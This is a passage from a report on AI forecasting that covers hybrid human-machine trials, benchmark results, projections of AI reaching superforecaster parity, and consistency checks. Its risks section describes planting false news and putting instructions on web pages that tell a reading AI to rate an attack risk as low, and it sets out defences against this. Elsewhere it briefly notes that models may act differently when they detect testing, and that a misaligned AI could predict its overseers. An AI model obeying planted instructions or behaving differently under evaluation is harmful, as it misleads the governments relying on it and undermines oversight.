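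A question about Bitcoin's hash rate explains much of this puzzle. The hash rate measures the network's computing power and is a very large number, but some people apparently gave Bitcoin's price instead. The bad assistant encouraged very large answers, which were closer to the truth on this question. When that question is excluded, the good assistant reduced errors by 41 percent and the bad one by 29 percent. Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned analysis.

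The trial shows that a strong chatbot helped more than a weak one. It had no group without a chatbot, and its analysis compared groups of people with each other, so it doesn't show whether people forecast better than the assistant would have alone. Its participants were not superforecasters, and only a couple of its questions resembled those a foreign ministry would ask.

Berger and colleagues studied a more formal way of combining people and machines, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and a machine each answer yes or no without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. When a person is right with probability *h*, a machine is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

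*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*mh*

The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the machine are both right, the machine is wrong but both people are right, and the first person is wrong but the machine and the tiebreaker are right. If people are right 70 percent of the time and the machine 80 percent, the tree is right 82.6 percent of the time. That is better than the machine alone or a majority vote of three people, which is right 78.4 percent of the time. The tree needs an average of 1.38 people per question, while the vote needs 2.42 if the third person votes only to break a tie. With these people, the tree is less accurate than the machine alone once the machine is right more than about 84 percent of the time.

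Berger and colleagues applied the tree to the two geopolitical datasets on which machines had beaten crowds of online recruits. The tree beat the three-person vote by 10.4 percentage points on Hybrid Forecasting Competition questions, with 28 percent fewer human judgements, and by 4.5 points on ForecastBench questions. But the machine alone beat the tree on both. The decisions in the real data were not independent, and the machine was well ahead of the people. Superforecasters might have contributed more than these people did.

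The tree can be adjusted to reflect a government's fears. The machine gives a probability, and its operator sets the threshold for counting it as a yes. If the threshold is 10 percent, an attack warning stands unless two people reject it. Those people must also judge whether the risk is above 10 percent, not whether they expect an attack.

How a person uses the machine may matter more than whether one is available. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot on 30 live Polymarket questions about economics, business and international relations. The participants worked in teams of three, but each gave a separate forecast. Ming sorted those who had a model into three styles after watching how they used it:

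| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone (average of four) | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

Of the 42 people who had a model, 33 belonged to groups that did worse than the models alone. Those who used the model to confirm a guess did worse than people with no AI, and worse than they would have done by always answering 50 percent. The nine who did best beat the average model but not the market. They scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well whatever their method. Because they worked in teams, the nine may provide only a few independent results. The pilot justifies the larger trial that Ming is preparing, but it doesn't support much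 beyond that.

### What people add once machines reach parity

Schoenegger and colleagues recall that people were much stronger than computers at chess before 1994. For about ten years after that, a person could still improve a computer's play, but by 2004 computers were far ahead. If forecasting follows the same course, the benefit of human-machine teams will be temporary.

Combining human and machine forecasts should help most when the two are equally accurate. The average of two forecasts has a Brier score that beats the mean of their separate scores by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. If a superforecaster team and a machine are equally accurate and typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging them improves the score by 0.01. At that difference, averaging would still beat the machine alone if the team trailed it by less than 0.02, which is how far GPT-4.5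 trailed the superforecasters in October 2025. If they differ by only 10 points, averaging helps only if the team trails by less than 0.005, and a team that mostly repeats the machine's forecast adds almost nothing.

Good Judgment argues for keeping people because they can work in teams and revise their forecasts, both of which it found lacking in ForecastBench, and because superforecasters can resist overreacting to dramatic news. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures markets swung toward expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. The company adds that an AI anchored to market prices could not have done the same. That is speculation, because the test it cites began with decisions in November 2024, after the crisis. The company also chose the example when the outcome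 was already known.

Good Judgment's argument about questions is stronger. In its post *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, the writer predicts that superforecasters shown a set of questions written by language models would have asked for repeated clarification. If a government asks a vague question, the forecast will mean almost nothing, however accurate the forecaster. The writer expects the models to get better at writing questions too. Good Judgment uses AI to generate questions and write reports, but keeps people involved in all its client work. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* calls for using superforecasters and AI together.

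One argument against involving human forecasters is the time and money they require. By Alexander's estimate, hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and thousands of dollars, while a machine answers in minutes. A ministry that wants forecasts for 50 versions of a sanctions package cannot hire 50 teams. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) also gives direct evidence that people may add nothing. In the contest it describes, which was to predict which new ventures would succeed, no pairing of a person with a model, even the best of each, beat the best model alone. The contest only merged finished forecasts, so it did not test people and models working together.

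de Neufville, who now thinks subjective judgement matters less than it once seemed, argues that people often use it because a full analysis would take too long, and a machine can do the full analysis. What is harder is using a forecast. Officials also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less so, and that requires a long series of questions about alternatives. A machine can answer them cheaply, but someone has to know which alternatives are politically possible.

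Working through a forecast also has value beyond the final number. Harford compares asking a machine for a forecast to having it write an essay, because in both cases the person skips the thinking. He cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A cabinet that debates the chance of war before seeing the machine's forecast keeps some of that benefit and produces an independent forecast to average with the machine's.

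### Official involvement

Official involvement is clearest in research. IARPA funded the tournament that identified the superforecasters and later the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and in 2017 it proposed a programme called FOCUS. Lee, Merrill and colleagues describe the plan for FOCUS as an early version of their own method. People would read reports of Civilization games played by computers and forecast how those games would have gone under different conditions. The organisers would then rerun the games under those conditions to score the forecasts.

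These programmes show what US intelligence officials wanted to test, but not whether anyone used a machine's forecast to decide on sanctions, troop movements or an evacuation, or which ministries, armed forces or international bodies consult such forecasts today. A contract or pilot project would not be sufficient evidence either. Good evidence would be an official record of the questions officials asked, the forecasts they received and the decisions that followed, with the forecasts scored afterwards. Alexander doubts there is much demand for forecasts and writes that it is hard to convince politicians to take them seriously.

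### Risks and safeguards

A forecast of 11.7 percent looks more exact than it is. An agency would need more than 200 independent questions with forecasts of about 10 percent to find out whether such events happen 8 percent of the time or 12. Giving a range instead helps only if the range is reliable. When Lee, Merrill and colleagues asked 28 models to forecast measles cases in American states between 1928 and 1962, the models' upper estimates were far too low. At 20 weeks ahead, the true number exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82 percent of the time, when it should have done so at most 25 percent of the time. As a safeguard, officials can check whether they would make the same decision if the forecast were half as high or twice as high. If not, they can look for a more limited step, such as sending home only the families of embassy staff.

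Shared errors are harder to notice because agreement between forecasters looks like confirmation. Suppose five agencies use different products that all run on the same language model. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the average of their forecasts has 84 percent of the error variance of a single forecast, compared with 20 percent if the errors were independent. The five forecasts are then equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Agencies can reduce the problem by using models from different developers and by recording their analysts' own forecasts before anyone sees the machine's. In the assistant trial, Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign that a shared chatbot made the group's median forecast worse, but that result also changed when they removed the Bitcoin question.

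A model's explanations deserve less trust than their fluency suggests. Harford observes that language models, like human experts, are good at giving plausible justifications for their own answers. The people in Ming's pilot who sought confirmation from a model may have been misled this way, since a model can usually find reasons for the view its user already holds. Officials can test an explanation by changing its premises. If the system attributes its forecast of an attack to troop movements near a border, an analyst can remove the reports of those movements and run it again. If the probability barely changes, the stated reason did not produce the forecast. Analysts can also ask what observable signs should appear in the next month if the explanation is right, and check whether they do.

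An adversary may try to mislead the system through its searches. A false article can easily pass a filter that checks only for relevance. Suppose a system puts the chance of an attack at 8 percent, and a planted report describes field hospitals near the border. If such a report would be five times as likely before an attack as otherwise, a forecaster who believes it should raise the estimate to 30 percent. If the report appears on three websites and the system treats them as independent, the estimate rises to 92 percent. A government preparing a real attack could do the reverse and plant reports of troops going home. It could also hide its plans by putting instructions on a web page for any AI reading it to rate the risk as low.

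Running the system ten times does not protect against a planted story, because all ten runs may find the same article. Searching widely also makes the system more vulnerable, since it is easy to plant a story on an obscure foreign site that no human analyst would visit. Tournament results are a poor measure of this danger, because hardly anyone has a reason to deceive a bot on questions such as next month's petrol price.

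The best defence against planted reports is to trace each report to its origin and count it once, however many sites repeat it. The system can also rerun the forecast without each source in turn and alert an analyst when one outlet accounts for most of a change. Governments can check the most important claims against satellite images or their own intelligence, which are harder to fake than a news site. These checks slow the forecast, and a strict list of approved sources would discard some of the local reporting that gives machines their advantage. The checks also don't stop an adversary from moving a market price that the system reads.

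The holder of the best private system could gain an advantage. In the embassy example, a government whose system could separate the 4 percent risks from the 16 percent ones would lose 70 units where its rival lost 100, and in a crisis it might also see sooner which threats were bluffs. Some leading systems are already opaque. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute noted that one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The advantage may not last long, because general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, by Alexander's estimate. Public benchmarks would help governments and the public judge the gap, but they can rank only the systems whose owners choose to enter, and an army or a trading firm with a clear lead would have good reason to stay out.

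## Measuring forecasting ability beyond the human level

A system that forecast better than any person would give its owner an advantage in almost any contest with other people, not just in a military crisis. A trading firm could price in the end of a war before its rivals did. A negotiator who knew how likely the other side was to accept each offer could avoid conceding more than necessary. Safety researchers also worry that an AI system with goals its developers did not intend would be harder to stop if it could predict their reactions. The same ability could also help the researchers. Alexander points out that people who work on AI safety take forecasts more seriously than politicians do, so good machine forecasts about AI could quickly influence AI policy and grants.

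In their 2025 safety frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to watching for dangerous abilities. All three set thresholds for help with biological weapons and for the automation of AI research, but none set one for forecasting. Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation comes closest, since manipulating people requires some ability to predict them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, has concentrated on similar dangers in its public reports. The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus therefore do most of the public measurement of AI forecasting, and Epoch AI, a research institute that follows AI progress, republishes the ForecastBench results.

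### Projections and what happened

In 2025 the election forecaster Nate Silver expected machines to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute cited their disagreement as a reason to look at the data, but trend lines also gave conflicting estimates.

*Forecasting AI Forecasting*, a June 2025 post, fits a line to the best ForecastBench scores by model release date and extrapolates it to the superforecasters' level on 19 December 2028. Those scores include estimates for open questions, based on crowd forecasts. With resolved questions alone, the date is 5 May 2034. Each line has only three data points, and according to the post, the dates will surely be wildly off.

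An extrapolation from computing power gave a much earlier date. Karger and colleagues had estimated that models would match superforecasters once training used about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, had already used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶. The largest training runs were growing 4.9-fold a year, so a model would have passed the mark about three months later. But superforecasters were still ahead that October. The upper end of the estimate's 95 percent interval was nearly 200 times Grok 3's total, so the estimate was very imprecise. The June post's guess of mid-2026, with an 80 percent interval from October 2025 to 2030, turned out to be close.

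The institute's trend projection was also fairly accurate. In January 2026, Bastani and colleagues compared the Brier scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.117) and a preview of Grok 4.20 from a year later (0.102). At that pace, the remaining gap of 0.017 would take a little over a year to close. They projected overall parity for November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from January 2026 to November 2027, and earlier parity on dataset questions (June) and market questions (August). Machines reached parity on dataset questions in May and on market questions at the end of June, and the institute announced overall parity in July.

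The overall date was later than both of the others, even though the overall score is the average of the other two scores. This is possible because one system can match the panel on dataset questions and another on market questions before any system matches it on both.

The July announcement was not really four months early, because it used an easier criterion. The trend line projected when the best machine's score would equal the panel's, whereas the announcement required only a difference too small for the test to detect. The pace of improvement also reflected both better models and better tools. The institute ran Claude without news, while Grok searched the web.

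Metaculus projected that simple bots would pass its Pros around June 2027. These bots all use nearly the same prompt, so the projected trend reflects improvements in the underlying models, not in scaffolds. On the leaderboard in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, which sets GPT-4o's score at zero, the Pros had 36 points and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had 19.5. Models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so a gap of 16 points would take about 18 months to close.

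The close contests of spring and summer 2026 do not test that projection, because the bot teams were made up of specialised systems. In July, Astral Codex Ten took the advantage of scaffolds into account and expected the best systems to reach parity in about six months. The summer results, which Wilson published in December, already showed no significant gap.

In its survey of experts, published on 23 February 2026, the institute asked when a machine would beat the 2024 panel's score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute described the superforecasters as the most bullish group, but Good Judgment replied that many of them had also argued that the benchmark favoured machines because its human baseline was old, many of its questions were data-heavy and new entries kept arriving. One superforecaster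 wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

Good Judgment's reading is fair, because someone can expect machines to win a test soon and still doubt that the test means much. But another superforecaster it quoted thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI, and the institute announced parity less than five months later.

| Projection | Made in | What had to happen | Date | Result by December 2026 |
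|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, trend lines | June 2025 | A model equals the 2024 panel | December 2028 or May 2034 | Statistical parity in July 2026 |
| Bastani and colleagues | January 2026 | A system equals the 2024 panel | November 2026 | Statistical parity in July 2026 |
| Median superforecaster, expert and member of the public | February 2026 | A system beats the 2024 panel | 2028, 2030 and 2033 | No clear win yet |
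| Metaculus | May 2026 | A simple bot passes the Pros | June 2027 | Still open |

In June 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 90 percent chance that an AI system would beat a team of Pros in a tournament before 2030, and Metaculus' *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros* now shows 98 percent. But a single win is enough for the question to resolve Yes. If bots and Pros were equally good and each had an even chance of winning a season, the chance that the bots would lose all nine seasons from 2027 to 2029 would be 1 in 512. A Yes would therefore be weak evidence of which side forecasts better.

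### Forecasts of AI progress

Most of these projections were too slow, and forecasters have also underestimated the speed of AI progress in general. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and machine forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of these problems. A proof made with AI followed in November, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

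One such miss proves little, because events with a 5 percent chance happen one time in twenty, but a pattern of misses is stronger evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks to humanity, and 38 of its near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. On those questions, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both groups underestimated AI progress.

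*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts of AI progress with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18.

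Some forecasters have predicted faster AI progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that several researchers published in 2025, described an extremely rapid rise in AI abilities. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that quantitative measures of progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress would take about 18 months. They raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent in July.

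AI forecasting ability seems to have improved faster than in the *AI 2027* scenario, which had the best AI reaching the border between amateur and professional forecasters in May 2026 and passing every human in August 2027. By the spring of 2026, the Metaculus bot team was already within about a point of the Pros.

Good forecasters' habits may explain part of the error. They start from base rates and expect things to stay mostly as they are, which works well for ceasefires and elections but badly for a technology that improves quickly. Metaculus gives an example from its early 2025 season, when forecasters were asked whether one of its bots would finish in the top 100 of a quarterly cup. Its bots were then ranked 277th and 299th, and the Pros put the chance at 0.7 percent. The bots put it at 81 percent, partly because they had failed to find their own rankings and were optimistic about AI.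 One bot did reach the top 100. In a head-to-head contest, the bots would gain 100 × ln(0.81/0.007), or about 475 points, enough to raise their average over 99 questions by almost 5.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people forecast AI abilities well by taking steady trend lines seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Their forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture were mostly wrong. A forecaster's record on technology is therefore weak evidence of how well they would forecast a war, and a record on wars also seems to be weak evidence of how well they would forecast technology.

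Superforecasters are no longer always the most cautious group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a 2026 survey, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. Alexander also reports that some experts see no special problem with forecasting AI. The misses on AI questions may amount to fewer separate errors than they seem to, because nearly all of these questions depend on the same pace of progress.

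### Why superhuman skill is hard to recognise

The first difficulty is that human forecasters now use AI, so the human baseline shifts with the machines it is used to measure. Suppose a machine knows the true probabilities and unaided superforecasters are always off by 10 percentage points. The machine then leads by an average of 0.01 Brier points. If the superforecasters read its forecasts and move halfway toward them, their error falls to 5 points and the lead falls to 0.0025. Detecting this smaller lead would take about four times as many questions, although the machine is no worse than before. A panel that never consults AI avoids this problem, but it no longer represents how good forecasters work.

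Noise already makes small gaps between forecasters hard to detect. In the Metaculus contest, if the gap stayed at its spring size, the Pros would need hundreds more shared questions to establish a lead. An unknown limit on how predictable events are makes small gaps even harder to assess. Suppose the best available evidence puts every event in a test at either 20 or 80 percent. Even a perfect forecaster would have an expected Brier score of 0.16. If superforecasters score 0.165, no machine with the same information can beat them by more than 0.005, and a perfect one would typically need about 490 independent questions to show a significant lead.

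Outside a simulator that researchers can replay, nobody knows the limit on how accurate forecasts can be. If a machine stays level with superforecasters, it may have stopped improving, or there may be little left to predict. The limit also depends on the information available. A system that finds an overlooked court filing may be able to go from 20 percent to near certainty without judging the rest of the evidence any better. The Forecasting Research Institute maintains that ForecastBench still has room to measure progress, because the superforecasters' median is a reference point that machines may exceed.

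On a large leaderboard such as ForecastBench's, a machine can rank first by luck. Suppose 100 machines are all exactly as accurate as the human panel, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.005. If the errors are independent, the top-ranked machine will on average appear about 0.0125 better than it is. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the leader on one set of questions and scoring it on another, as Metaculus does when it picks its bot team.

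The most important geopolitical questions may also take years to resolve. If a model forecasts in 2026 whether two countries will be at war in 2030, its developer will probably have replaced it several times before anyone can score the forecast.

Private systems may also be ahead of anything in the public tests. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that several people in the field thought specialised systems led plain models by more than the published estimate of nine months. A few top superforecasters also said they were no longer confident of beating the bots. These are impressions, but published results could easily lag behind the best private system. A model may also behave differently in a public test if it detects signs of being tested.

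### Consistency checks

Some tests of forecasting ability need neither a human baseline nor known outcomes. In a consistency check, a forecaster answers several logically related questions, and researchers look for answers that cannot all be right. Suppose a system gives an event a 60 percent chance of happening and a 50 percent chance of not happening. If it trades at those prices, someone can sell it two contracts, one for 60 cents that pays $1 if the event happens and one for 50 cents that pays $1 if it does not. The seller collects $1.10, pays out $1 whatever happens, and keeps 10 cents.

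The contradiction also worsens the system's Brier score whether or not the event happens. Cutting both forecasts by five percentage points, to 55 and 45 percent, improves the sum of the two scores from 0.41 to 0.405 if the event happens and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it does not, a gain of 0.005 either way. In general, if the two probabilities add up to 1 + *d*, subtracting *d*/2 from each improves the combined score by *d*²/2, whatever the outcome.

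In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks for tasks where people can no longer judge whether an answer is correct. They found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast a worse sports record for a later date than for an earlier one, although a record can only improve. They also found that a strong chess program gave different valuations to positions that were equivalent under the rules.

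Paleka and colleagues turned the sure-win bet into a general measure in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Their program writes related questions, collects a system's forecasts and calculates how much a trader could gain from the contradictions. The checks cover opposites, paraphrases, conditional forecasts and combinations of events. For example, the chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved, so a test that takes an afternoon gave some indication of accuracy, which normally takes months to measure.

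A similar check works on revisions. If a forecast moves from 50 to 80 percent in one step, the squared change is 0.09, which is also the fall in *p*(1 − *p*), from 0.25 to 0.16. For a forecaster who uses the evidence properly, the squared changes should on average add up to that fall. If the forecast instead goes from 50 to 70, back to 50 and then to 80, the squared changes add up to 0.17. One such path may reflect real swings in the news, but a system whose total exceeds the fall on average across many questions is overreacting. A total that is too low suggests that the system updates too slowly.

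These checks detect contradictions, but consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question passes the test of opposites, which requires the probabilities of an event and its absence to add up to 100 percent. So can one who greatly overestimates every danger, for example by giving a coup a 40 percent chance and its absence 60 percent when the true chance of a coup is 2 percent. Developers can also add a final step that removes contradictions without adding knowledge. Failing a check proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but passing it doesn't prove that a system is better than a person. The correlation that Paleka and colleagues found may also weaken among future systems if almost all of them pass.

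### Prices, fresh panels and stages

Even if a machine forecasts better than humans, its accuracy still has to be measured against outcomes. Market prices are a useful reference because they keep changing with the news, unlike forecasts from a 2024 panel. Dominus recommends that ForecastBench publish the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price. That score would remain useful after a new human panel makes its forecasts, because it depends only on the questions. But a machine that trades in a market moves the price toward its own forecast, which narrows its measured lead. Many questions about wars and diplomacy also have no actively traded market.

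A fixed model can also serve as the reference, as GPT-4o does on Metaculus's leaderboard. But its forecasts can get worse as its training data age, making other forecasters seem to improve. Metaculus cites the Daily Oracle benchmark, on which models' accuracy fell over four years by 21.5 percent on true-or-false questions and 11.3 percent on multiple-choice questions. Giving the models news reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

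Fresh human panels remain the most direct comparison. Organisers could randomly assign half of a panel to work without AI, and have everyone forecast the same questions at the same time as the machine. Comparing the machine with the unaided half would show whether it is better than people, and comparing it with the other half would show whether people with AI are better still. Organisers should also test whether adding the human forecasts to the machine's still improves accuracy. If adding them no longer helped on wars, elections or any other topic, that would be much stronger evidence of superhuman ability than a lead on a leaderboard.

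Long-range questions can provide evidence of forecasting skill before the final deadline if forecasters break them into stages. Suppose a system gives a 50 percent chance that two countries open peace talks by the end of 2027, a 40 percent chance that any such talks produce a draft treaty by the end of 2028, and a 50 percent chance that any such draft is signed by the end of 2030. The chance of a treaty by that route is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Anyone can score the first forecast at the end of 2027 and, if talks have begun, the second a year later. Otherwise the second cannot be scored, and the system must revise its forecasts for the later stages.

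Three years into the institute's 2022 tournament, partial results from 38 early questions were enough to show that superforecasters and experts had both beaten educated members of the public, and in which direction both groups had erred on AI. The tournament's questions about catastrophes later in the century remain open.
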